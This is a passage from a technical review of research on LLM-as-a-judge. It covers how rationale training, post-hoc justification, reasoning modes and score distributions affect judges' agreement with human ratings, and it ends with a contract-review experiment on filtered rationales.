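Whether rewriting the instructions or the scale helped more depended on what the original codebook lacked. For response correctness, new instructions alone raised τ from 0.354 to 0.374, while a new scale alone raised it only to 0.359. For summary consistency, the new instructions barely raised τ (from 0.166 to 0.168), while the new scale raised it to 0.185.

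With the R1 codebooks, the four models also agreed more with one another. Their average intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency between raters where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.580 to 0.621. On story engagement it fell from 0.883 to 0.810, even though agreement with humans improved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old codebook had encouraged a bias that all four models shared. That explanation fits the numbers, but they did not test it.

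The comparisons don't include a codebook that a model rewrote without seeing any rationales. A capable model might improve a vague scale just by making it more specific, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from matching the rationales to human scores.

### What agreement says about the raters' thinking

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their inferred traces are high-fidelity proxies for the way human judges reason. Their results don't support such a strong claim, and earlier in the paper they say that the validity of the traces is outside its scope. Better agreement on held-out items shows that the rationales help a student model predict how people will rate something new, but not that the raters had those reasons, because different reasons can lead to the same score.

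One of the published traces gives a story 2 for engagement because its scenes jump: a man is feeding his family, and then a genie and a sudden storm appear without explanation. A rater who followed the plot but found it dull would also have given it a 2, as would one who only disliked the ending. The filter would keep the model's rationale in every case, because it selects the reasons a model gives when its score matches the human's. Those may differ from the rater's own reasons.

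For three of the five datasets, the target was the median of the raters' scores, so there may be no single line of thought to recover. If three raters give 2, 3 and 4, the training set contains an explanation of a 3, a score that two of them did not give.

The near tie between the two teachers illustrates the limits of agreement as a test. R1's rationales brought average τ to 0.281 and gpt-oss-120b's to 0.280. If the two models gave different reasons for the same scores, these figures could not show whose reasons were closer to the raters' own.

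A better test would involve the raters. Zhang and colleagues propose that future raters give a score and then choose which of several model-written traces best matches their thinking. This would be far cheaper than asking people to write their reasons. But people might choose the trace that sounds best rather than the one that describes what they did, so their choices could still measure plausibility.

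### Telling the teacher the answer

Many commercial models hide their thinking, so it can't be sampled. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried showing the model the human score and having it explain how someone could arrive at that score. They then deleted every explicit mention of the score and kept the explanation only if another model could still infer the score from the rest.

They used the surviving explanations to rewrite three codebooks. For story engagement, the rewritten codebook reached a τ of 0.330, compared with 0.303 for the original and 0.380 for the one based on rationales written without the score. For summary consistency, the figures were 0.172, 0.166 and 0.188, in the same order. For response correctness, τ was slightly higher with the explanations (0.376 against 0.370), but the mean squared error rose from the original codebook's 1.920 to 2.275.

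In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) built a training set from justifications of known labels. They began with HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 response pairs for which people had chosen a winner and written feedback and a comparison. They trained a 14-billion-parameter "preference-proving model" on this data. It reads the question, both responses and the label, and writes an argument for the label. They then used it to write rationales for about a million labelled pairs that had none.

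The method covers the hard items that a filter drops. The prover does not need to find the right verdict, so it writes a rationale for every item, including those an unaided teacher would confidently get wrong.

The same happens with wrong labels. A filter with a good teacher removes many items with flipped labels, but a prover on its own removes none and writes a justification for the worse response each time.

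The resulting text is also a justification after the fact. It gives feedback on each response, compares them and ends with a conclusion, as if the comparison had produced the conclusion. But the conclusion was in the prover's prompt before it wrote the first word. Let π(r | x, y) be the probability that the prover writes rationale r for item x when it sees label y. The student reads only x, so if it learned its training set perfectly it would write r with probability

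$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\pi(r \mid x, y).$$

A judge that picked a verdict y before writing anything, then wrote an argument for it, would produce the same texts. The student may in effect settle its verdict in the opening words, for example by calling Response A "mostly helpful", and use the remaining tokens to defend it. The same equation holds for filtered rationales, with q in place of π. But the model wrote those rationales while trying to find the verdict, so they can include a comparison that decided it or a first impression that the model later dropped.

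### Choosing among justifications

For each pair, Wang and colleagues sampled four rationales from the prover and kept the one with the highest score on

$$\text{Score}(r) = -\frac{\log \pi(r \mid x, y)}{\log \pi(r)},$$

where π(r) is the probability of the same text when the prover sees neither the item nor the label. Both logarithms are negative, so the score is at most zero when the text is certain given its context, and falls as the text becomes harder to predict from that context.

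Suppose a generic rationale, "Response A is clearer and more helpful", has a log-probability of −60 in context and −75 without it, for a score of −0.8. A longer rationale that discusses a particular error in Response B has log-probabilities of −100 and −200, for a score of −0.5. The longer one scores higher because the context makes it much easier to predict.

The score therefore discourages stock phrases, but it does not test whether a rationale is true, because an invented error can be as specific as a real one. The formula also uses the item and the label together, so a rationale could score well by quoting both responses at length, even if nothing in it favored the recorded winner. Comparing the probability of the same rationale under the two possible labels would isolate the label's contribution.

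### GRAM-R²'s results

Wang and colleagues trained students with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters on the million pairs and their new rationales, followed by three rounds of self-training. In each round, the student predicted winners for unlabeled pairs, the prover wrote rationales for those predictions, and the student trained on the half million pairs whose labels it was most confident in. To limit errors, they also took a majority vote over several predictions for each pair and discarded rationales that were too long or badly formatted. But the prover wrote rationales supporting every label it received, including wrong ones. Finally, the students trained on the human-written reasons in HelpSteer3.

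The table compares them with judges of the same size trained on the same million labels without rationales. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences between responses. JudgeBench, which was also used to test CompassJudger-2, covers factual correctness. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, labels only | 79.2 | 76.9 |
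| 8B, GRAM-R² | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| 3B, labels only | 77.1 | 76.6 |
| 3B, GRAM-R² | 83.8 | 80.3 |

GRAM-R² had both rationales and 1.5 million extra pairs, so this table doesn't separate their effects. The extended version, *GRAM-R²* (2025), includes a variant of the 8-billion-parameter judge that self-trained on its predicted labels without rationales. It scored 80.4 per cent on RM-Bench, only 1.2 points above the label-only judge. Most of the improvement therefore depended on rationales, though the full model again both learned from them and wrote one before each verdict.

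Another variant used the prover only for the labelled pairs and trained on the judge's own rationales for the unlabelled pairs. It reached 84.1 per cent, so using the prover's rationales instead of the judge's in this stage added a further 1.6 points. A variant without the million labelled pairs scored 82.6 per cent.

The rationale-trained judge was also more useful as a source of rewards. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on its verdicts, GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to those of a standard baseline 13.8 per cent of the time after correcting for length, compared with 10.2 per cent when they used the label-only judge. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because GPT-4 is itself an LLM judge.

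### A few good rationales or many weaker ones

Accuracy gains from rationales also depend on which ones the student copies. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) cut 10,000 preference pairs to 707. They kept pairs that the untrained judge got wrong at least once in three attempts, removed near-duplicates and checked the labels for accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a rationale for each remaining pair.

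Fine-tuning on these 707 rationales raised Llama 3 8B's RewardBench score from 68.8 to 76.5 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B's from 77.4 to 80.0. Choosing difficult pairs contributed little. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 items from the same source, it scored 75.4 per cent with randomly selected pairs and 76.1 with pairs it had misjudged. With 1,000 random items from a noisier dataset of chatbot comparisons, it scored 68.3, no better than before fine-tuning.

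The researchers then tried larger datasets, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF, with the 707 items mixed in. In the table, "correct rationales" means fine-tuning on rationales whose verdict matched the recorded one, which the researchers treat as a form of rejection sampling. Think-J adds reinforcement learning. All figures are RewardBench scores.

| Student and dataset | Only the 707 | Labels only | Correct rationales | Think-J |
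|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HH-RLHF | 76.5 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 76.5 | 54.6 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | 80.0 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 79.8 | 85.3 |

In every row, the student did better with the 707 R1 rationales alone than with the larger set of correct rationales. The larger sets used rationales from a small critic model and had different labels, so either difference could explain the gap. Training on correct rationales did better than label-only training twice, the same once and worse once. The largest improvement, on HelpSteer2 with Llama, was over a label-only judge that had fallen far below its untrained score.

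Reinforcement learning gave the best score in all four rows. These scores slightly overstate its performance, because Huang and colleagues tried offline and online versions and reported whichever did better.

The online version rewarded correct verdicts and a valid format, with an optional term for how strongly the judge preferred the winner. The offline version used the critic, which had learned to write rationales after being shown the verdict. When the judge was right, the critic wrote a rationale for the wrong verdict, and when the judge was wrong, it wrote one for the right verdict. This gave each item a good and a bad rationale for DPO.

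With HelpSteer2, Llama reached 83.2 per cent accuracy and Qwen 83.3 when trained on critic-written rationales, compared with 81.2 and 81.7 when trained on pairs built by sampling from the judge. Rationales written to justify a given verdict also worked better than sampled ones in the GRAM-R² ablation. Both comparisons measure accuracy rather than faithfulness, and a student may judge well after copying arguments that played no part in reaching the verdict.

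### Shorter and richer rationales

R1 writes a long thinking trace, then a short explanation of its decision. Huang and colleagues removed the trace and trained the student only on the explanation, because they reasoned that one key factor is usually enough to decide between two responses. Their ablation used Llama 3 8B on HelpSteer2, followed by either kind of reinforcement learning.

| R1 rationales before reinforcement learning | Offline | Online |
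|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| Full text | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Short explanation only | 83.2 | 84.1 |

Starting with the short explanations improved the results of online training by 3.3 points, while starting with the full text lowered them by 2.1. A long rationale from a strong model can therefore be worse than none, at least for an 8-billion-parameter student on general comparisons. But the short explanations are less likely than the full text to show how R1 reached its verdict, because R1 wrote them as summaries after deciding.

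Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, tried instead to make rationales more detailed. Before comparing responses A and B, their teacher, GPT-4o, compared each of them with other models' responses to the same question. The researchers kept the comparisons that A or B had lost, since these tended to name specific faults, and removed the outcomes. GPT-4o read these criticisms before writing its final comparison of A and B. Its own average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 73.6 to 80.3 per cent.

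The researchers fine-tuned small judges on either these richer rationales or GPT-4o's ordinary ones, using the same preference data. The figures are average accuracies on the five benchmarks.

| Student | Training items | Ordinary rationales | Richer rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 57.7 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30,000 | 60.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 56.6 | 57.4 |
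| Qwen2.5 7B | 30,000 | 61.1 | 63.0 |

Richer rationales helped every time, by 0.8 to 3.5 points. In their introduction, the researchers claim an improvement of 4.5 to 5.6 points for the Qwen judge, but with equal amounts of data it gained only 0.8 or 1.9. A Qwen judge trained on 60,000 rationales of both kinds (66.7 per cent) did score 5.6 points higher than one trained on 30,000 ordinary rationales, but the second judge had half as much training text.

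Even the smaller gains may not come from detail. GPT-4o judged more accurately when it had read the criticisms, so its more detailed rationales may also have ended in the right verdict more often. A fair test of detail would use only items where both rationales end in the same correct verdict.

### Stronger teachers and better-matched ones

A more capable teacher does not reliably produce better training text, although two results suggest training on rationales from the strongest reasoner available. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, rationales from GPT-4o, which has no separate thinking stage, raised the Qwen student's average τ to 0.237, well below the 0.281 from R1's. Huang and colleagues likewise found R1's rationales much better than those of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without R1's training in long reasoning.

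The *GRAM-R²* experiments suggest the opposite. The researchers had different models write rationales for 100,000 labelled pairs after showing them the labels, then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on each model's rationales. They prompted GPT-4o and R1 directly, but first trained the smaller teacher models on HelpSteer3's human-written reasons.

| Teacher | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.7 | 63.6 |
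| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained | 74.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained | 74.8 | 74.4 |

Every trained teacher beat R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Size helped among the trained Qwen models, but going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added only half a point on RM-Bench. The trained teachers had the advantage of training on 40,500 examples of human reasons, and they could pass on what they learned to the student. R1's strength may also matter less when it is given the answer, since it then has to explain a choice rather than make one.

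The student scored 3.3 points higher on RM-Bench with the 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher than with the Qwen teacher of the same size. The student was the same Llama model as the teacher, so it may have learned more easily from phrasing similar to its own. Mahan and colleagues suspected a mismatch of this kind when GPT-4's rationales made their Llama judge worse. However, one pair of teachers is weak evidence. Repeating the comparison with a Qwen student would show whether students learn better from teachers in their own model family or whether the Llama teacher is better for both.

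## The same judge with and without a rationale: what reasoning adds at the moment of judging

In the experiments so far, the judges trained on rationales also wrote one before each verdict, so their gains could have come from the training, the writing or both. The effect of the writing is easier to isolate in a judge that hasn't been trained on rationales. Some recent hybrid models, including the Qwen3 family, can either think at length before answering or answer directly, using the same weights. If a hybrid judges the same items in both modes, a difference in accuracy too large to be chance must come from what it wrote before the verdict.

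### Qwen3 with its reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared the same judges with and without a rationale. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They chose the better of two responses on JudgeBench (620 items), RewardBench (2,985) and RewardBench 2 (1,763), a newer set that also tests factuality and precise instruction following.

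The non-reasoning judge was still prompted to give a short explanation before its verdict, so the experiment compares long reasoning with a brief rationale. A verdict with no rationale might have done better or worse.

The table shows overall accuracy in per cent. The last column is the number of tokens used with reasoning divided by the number used without it.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Token ratio |
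|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.04 | 78.35 | 19.1 |
| 4B | 81.96 | 86.50 | 6.3 |
| 8B | 82.20 | 87.86 | 6.4 |

The token ratios come from a variant in which the judge first decided whether to reason. It reasoned on more than 99 per cent of items, so the ratios are close to those for a judge that always reasons.

Reasoning helped the smallest model most, but that model also needed the most extra computation for it. A developer could use that computation to run a larger model instead. The work of writing a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If all three models write short explanations of similar length, the 1.7B judge with reasoning does about eight times the writing work of the 4B judge without it, and is still 3.6 points less accurate. For the 4B judge, reasoning improves accuracy more than moving to a larger model does. Reasoning adds 4.5 points, while moving to 8B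 without reasoning adds only 0.2, but the 4B judge with reasoning does about three times the writing work of the 8B judge without it.

### Which comparisons gain

Across all three benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy most, and with the least extra computation, in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and lowered accuracy on some of them.

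Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had reached a similar result on RewardBench with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They showed each judge every pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first response could not raise its score. RewardBench's "reasoning" category covers mathematics and code, and "hard chat" contains pairs chosen to be difficult. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

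| Category | 0.6B off | 0.6B on | 1.7B off | 1.7B on | 4B off | 4B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 44.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 | 48.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

The average gain was about 10 points at every model size, but it was spread differently across tasks. The smallest model gained 19 points on ordinary chat and almost nothing on hard chat, where it stayed below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The 4B model had little room to improve on ordinary chat but gained 19 points on hard chat. In mathematics and code, all three models gained about 19 points or more.

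The two teams agree that reasoning helps most with mathematics and code and least with safety. Their results are not fully independent, because both used Qwen3 and RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues also compared two Llama judges, and accuracy rose from 67.3 per cent without reasoning to 79.9 per cent with it. However, the reasoning judge was a separate model that DeepSeek had trained further, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

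An average gain doesn't show how often reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Jayarao and colleagues also counted these cases, and their figures closely match the 4B model's accuracy in three of the four categories.

| Category | Both right | Only reasoning right | Only non-reasoning right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hard chat | 56.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% |
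| Safety | 81.5% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Reasoning | 79.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

When the two modes disagreed about mathematics or code, the reasoning mode was right nine times in ten. They rarely disagreed about ordinary chat, and when they did, the reasoning mode was right only six times in ten. A perfect method of choosing between the two verdicts would score at most 4 points higher than always using the reasoning mode (third column).

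Two cases from Zhang and colleagues suggest why reasoning improves some judgments more than others. The first was a mathematics problem that depended on how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is eight, because seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 and one of them, 49, contributes a second factor. The non-reasoning judge preferred the response with the more detailed explanation, even though it miscounted the contribution of 49. The reasoning judge worked out the count and chose the other response. In the second case, one response attributed the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The relevant fact was already available in both modes, so the extra reasoning did not change the verdict.

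Safety verdicts depend more on a policy, such as when a model should refuse a request, and a judge cannot work out someone else's policy by reasoning longer. Jayarao and colleagues gave the non-reasoning judge a written rubric that defined a correct refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests. Safety accuracy rose from 84.2 to 95.3 per cent for the 4B judge, which reached only 87.7 with reasoning and no rubric, and from 71.6 to 84.5 for the 1.7B judge. They describe the rubric as consistently better across sizes, but the 0.6B judge fell from 47.8 to 44.0, so a judge apparently needs some minimum ability to apply a rubric.

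### What the extra tokens cost

Jayarao and colleagues report that reasoning increases the 4B model's computation less than twofold, while Zhang and colleagues report more than six times as many tokens with reasoning. Both figures can be right because the first includes all the model's arithmetic, including processing the prompt, while the second apparently includes only generated tokens.

Suppose a prompt with two responses has 900 tokens, a short explanation has 160 and a long one has 1,000. The long explanation is 6.25 times as long as the short one, but the total number of tokens processed rises only 1.8 times, from 1,060 to 1,900. If writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, the judgment with the long explanation costs 3.2 times as much. The 6.25-fold difference matters most to a developer waiting for a verdict, because models write tokens one after another but can read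 a prompt in parallel.

The ratio also varies with the material. With the 4B model, reasoning used 11.2 times as many tokens as judging without it on general instructions from the Magpie Ultra dataset, and 3.4 times as many on the safety items in WildGuardMix.

Zhang and colleagues responded by training a router, a small network that reads numerical summaries of the question and responses and decides whether the judge should reason. Let z be an item, l its label, a the chosen mode, Φ<sub>a</sub>(z) the verdict in that mode and c(z, a) its token cost. The basic router solves

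$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\Phi_a(z)=l]\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(z,a)] \le C,$$

where π gives the probability of each mode and C is the budget. A router trained on one kind of item may choose badly on another. The full method, called RACER, therefore gives extra weight during training to items on which the current choices produce wrong verdicts, and can do the same for items that cost a lot.

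On the Llama pair, RACER reached 79.4 per cent accuracy with 2.05 times the compute of judging without reasoning. Constant reasoning reached 79.9 per cent with 4.12 times the compute. Reasoning equally often on randomly chosen items gave 73.0 per cent with 2.44 times the compute. With a slightly larger budget, RACER scored 80.9 per cent, a point above constant reasoning, because it skipped reasoning on some of the items where reasoning did harm. The judge could not replace the router, because it selected reasoning for nearly every item.

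More reasoning does not always help, even on mathematics. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default reasoning setting and again at a high one. Its reasoning rose from about 2,400 tokens per proof to 10,400, and the total cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Its agreement with the reference on whether a proof passed was 0.840 both times, because the ten decisions that changed cancelled out. With gpt-oss-120b, going from minimal to maximum effort raised agreement from 0.72 to 0.84. Gemini already reasoned a good deal at its default setting, so its result shows that a longer rationale did not improve agreement but does not suggest that it could do without one.

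### Evidence that reasoning adds little or does harm

Most of the gains so far come from tasks where the judge chooses between two responses, one of which is often demonstrably wrong. Many judges instead have to predict how people would rate a text, and the results on that task are much less favorable to reasoning.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had rated for qualities such as grammar, toxicity, coherence and how engaging a conversation is. The researchers first told 11 models not to explain their answers, then tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering. The added reasoning did not reliably improve agreement with the human raters.

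These were general-purpose models from 2024, without the training in long reasoning that Qwen3 received, so the result does not rule out gains from newer models. It does show that asking a model for reasons is not enough to improve its judgments. GPT-4o, the strongest model, also rated solutions to school arithmetic problems well without explanations, and its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ones. On one set of dialogues the correlation was only 0.22. Step-by-step reasoning is unlikely to help much when a judge does not share the raters' idea of a good conversation.

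In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) compared each model trained to reason with a similar non-reasoning model on scoring translations and news summaries. For summaries, they measured Kendall's τ with human ratings, averaged over coherence, consistency, relevance and fluency. For English-to-German translations, they used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the judge's scores rise in exact proportion to the human ones.

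| Non-reasoning and reasoning models | Summaries | English–German translation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.399, 0.351 | 0.490, 0.364 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and R1 Llama 70B | 0.375, 0.315 | 0.590, 0.421 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and R1 Qwen 32B | 0.393, 0.355 | 0.521, 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and R1 Llama 8B | 0.228, 0.174 | 0.476, 0.310 |
| GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini (high effort) | 0.346, 0.337 | 0.410, 0.577 |

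The reasoning model did worse in every comparison except one. However, each row compares two separately trained models, and the researchers only presume that GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini are counterparts. DeepSeek's extra training on mathematics and logic may have damaged the model's ability to handle language, which would lower its scores even if reasoning itself were harmless.

OpenAI's o3-mini has several effort settings, which allows a closer comparison within the same model. Going from low to high effort raised its correlation on English–German translation from 0.471 to 0.577 and on Chinese–English from 0.491 to 0.568, but barely changed its summary scores. Larionov and colleagues had the judge find and classify errors in each translation before scoring it, which gave it something specific to check.

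The same explanation would predict gains on summary consistency, which depends on whether the summary matches the article. DeepSeek-R1 did far better than V3 there (0.565 against 0.331), and R1 Qwen 32B also beat its counterpart. But the reasoning model did worse in the other three pairs, so the need to check facts is only a rough guide to when reasoning will help.

How the judge reasons may matter as well. *Rethinking LLM Judges* covers two sets of competition mathematics solutions with human grades. Although the tasks were mathematical, free-form reasoning often made the judges' grades less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with the human grades. One difference from RewardBench is that a grader must place a partly correct solution on a scale, which takes more than finding an error. Agreement was often higher when the prompt set a structure for the reasoning than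 when the judge scored without reasoning, most clearly for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. The most reliable method was to have the judge compare the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. It was among the three best methods for all five models and the best for three of them.

### How one rationale can erase a difference

Scoring is open to a kind of harm that has nothing to do with bad reasoning. Before a judge prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Software usually keeps only the most likely one, but it can also compute the mean,

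$$m(x) = \sum_s s\; p(s \mid x).$$

Suppose a judge that writes no rationale gives answer A a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. It gives answer B a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The two answers tie if we compare their most likely scores, which are both 4, but A is ahead if we compare their mean scores, which are 4.4 and 3.6.

Now the judge writes a rationale before scoring each answer. Each rationale ends by calling the answer good with minor flaws, which makes a score of 4 almost certain. If the judge gives each answer a 4 with probability 0.98, and a 3 or a 5 with probability 0.01 each, both mean scores are exactly 4.0. The judge's slight preference for A has disappeared, although neither rationale contains an error.

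*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured this narrowing on a nine-point scale. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.103 without a rationale and 0.039 with one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.101 and 0.060.

They then compared accuracy on RewardBench. In one format the judge scored each response separately, and in the other it read both and picked one. All figures below use the mean. When the judge picks one response, the mean is the average probability of each choice over both orders of the responses. Prometheus 2 is a model its developers had already trained as a judge.

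| Judge | Scoring, no rationale | Scoring, rationale | Picking, no rationale | Picking, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 72.7 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 | 63.8 | 59.1 | 63.9 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.8 | 69.7 |

When judges scored responses separately, leaving out the rationale raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average, but by only 1.4 points when the researchers used just the most likely score. Most of the benefit therefore depended on using the spread of probabilities, as the example would suggest. Without a rationale, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35 per cent of pairs, and the mean score was higher for the right response in 69 per cent of those ties.

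Reasoning instead improved the three small judges' accuracy when they read both responses and picked one. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is harder for a small model, so reasoning helps it more than the lost information hurts it. Llama's results on mathematics and code support this explanation. Writing a rationale lowered its accuracy from 81.9 to 70.2 per cent when it scored responses separately, but raised it from 64.6 to 78.3 per cent when it picked between them.

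These rationales were brief explanations, mostly from models without training in long reasoning, so the drop on mathematics and code does not contradict Qwen3's large gains on the same kind of item. But because of that drop, a developer with an ordinary small model should try separate scoring with no rationale, which takes little compute, before adding explanations.

### When averaging over rationales helps

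Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, so each response got a single fixed rationale. A judge that samples its tokens can write several different ones. The spread of its scores then has two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x, r)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(m(x, r)\big),$$

where m(x, r) is the mean score after rationale r. The first part is the doubt that remains once a rationale is written, which is small if the rationale settles the score. The second is the disagreement between rationales, and a single rationale cannot reveal it.

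Suppose 60 per cent of the rationales for answer A lead firmly to a score of 4 and 40 per cent to a 5, while 60 per cent of those for answer B lead to a 4 and 40 per cent to a 3. Averaging the scores from k sampled rationales per answer puts A ahead unless all 2k rationales lead to a 4, which has probability 0.6<sup>2k</sup>. The chance of a tie is 36 per cent with one rationale per answer, 4.7 per cent with three and 0.6 per cent with five.

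The developer has to average the scores, because a majority vote among many rationales would usually give both answers a 4 and restore the tie. When the judge picks between two responses, as in Mahan and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote discards much less information, since each vote is already a comparison of the two.

Averaging scores across sampled rationales cannot separate answers A and B if every rationale for either answer leads to a 4, even if the judge would have scored them differently without a rationale. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that most of the rationales share. Sampling can therefore recover the range of scores the judge gives after reasoning, but this may not match the same model's distribution when it scores directly.

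Sampling several rationales per response multiplies the computation, which is already high, so it makes sense to sample more only where the scores vary. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of queries among many responses. Its method estimates the variance of each response's score as results come in and gives more of the later queries to responses with higher variance. A response that gets the same score every time needs few queries. In the example, the individual scores for A have a standard deviation of 0.49, so the average of four has a standard error of about 0.24.

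Repeating a verdict is a poor substitute for reasoning when the judge's mistake is systematic. Jayarao and colleagues combined several verdicts from the non-reasoning 4B judge, which used three times the computation of a single verdict. Accuracy on mathematics and code rose only from 77.1 to 77.8 per cent. A single verdict with reasoning raised accuracy to 96.1 per cent and used 2.45 times the computation of one without.

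### What a gain in accuracy leaves open

On this evidence, reasoning is worth using when a judge compares two responses and can work out which is wrong, especially in mathematics and code. It also helps larger models with deliberately difficult chat pairs. It adds little for ordinary chat, and for safety a good rubric can help more. Reasoning may worsen separate scores for qualities such as fluency. These results concern untrained judges, and fine-tuning could change how much a judge depends on writing out its reasons.

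Even the 19-point gain on mathematics and code does not show that the reasons are sound. Turning the reasoning off removes the entire text, so the experiment shows that writing it helped, but not which parts helped. A long rationale gives the model more computation as well as more arguments, and it can contain both a useful calculation and a false claim. For example, a judge might correctly count eight factors of 7 in 50! and choose the right answer, but say that the other response missed the 7 in 14 when it had really missed the second 7 in 49. The 4B judge also gave the right verdict both with and without reasoning on about 80 per cent of the mathematics and code items, and accuracy cannot show whether the long rationale had any effect on those.

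In one of the cases where reasoning did harm, a medical multiple-choice question asked for a single answer, and the label favored Response B, which chose option D. The reasoning judge discussed tuning forks at length, decided that option I was correct and chose Response A. The non-reasoning judge chose B, but it described D, G and I as all correct and preferred B because that response was more detailed and settled on one of them.

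## Bare verdicts against filtered rationales: the contract review experiment

A company with thousands of recorded decisions can train a small judge on the decisions alone, or first have a model write rationales for them. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, compared the two approaches at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on bare verdicts and another on filtered rationales with quotations. Both copies then had to judge new contracts and quote the passages that supported their verdicts.

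The contracts came from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a public dataset of 607 non-disclosure agreements, each paired with the same 17 statements, such as that the recipient may share some confidential information with its employees. Each contract-statement pair is one row. Annotators recorded whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. In the first two cases they also marked every sentence or list item that served as evidence. This can take careful reading, because a contract may forbid disclosure to anyone and then exempt employees, sometimes pages later.

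Many companies keep the verdict of such a review but not the passages it was based on. To imitate this, Nayakanti and colleagues hid the evidence marks until the final evaluation. The training contracts supplied 7,191 verdicts. The test set had 2,091 rows from 123 other contracts, and people had marked evidence on 1,188 of those rows.

Both copies started from Qwen3.5-9B and trained for one pass over their data with the same settings. The label-only targets averaged 71 characters and the rationales 1,294. Label-only training took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card. The rationale method took 9.7 hours, most of it spent generating rationales.

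### From 75,334 candidates to 6,938 rationales

The student and Gemma-4-31B, a larger open model from Google, wrote the candidate rationales. Each model made one attempt at every row, always taking the most likely next token. If the verdict did not match the recorded verdict, the student made 32 more attempts with random sampling, and Gemma made 8. The first gate kept only candidates whose verdict matched the recorded one.

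| Attempts | Rows tried | Candidates | Rows with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, first attempt | 7,191 | 7,191 | 5,908 (82.2%) |
| Student, first attempt | 7,191 | 7,191 | 5,607 (78.0%) |
| Gemma, 8 more | 1,283 | 10,264 | 245 (19.1%) |
| Student, 32 more | 1,584 | 50,688 | 1,248 (78.8%) |
| All | 7,191 | 75,334 | 6,938 (96.5%) |

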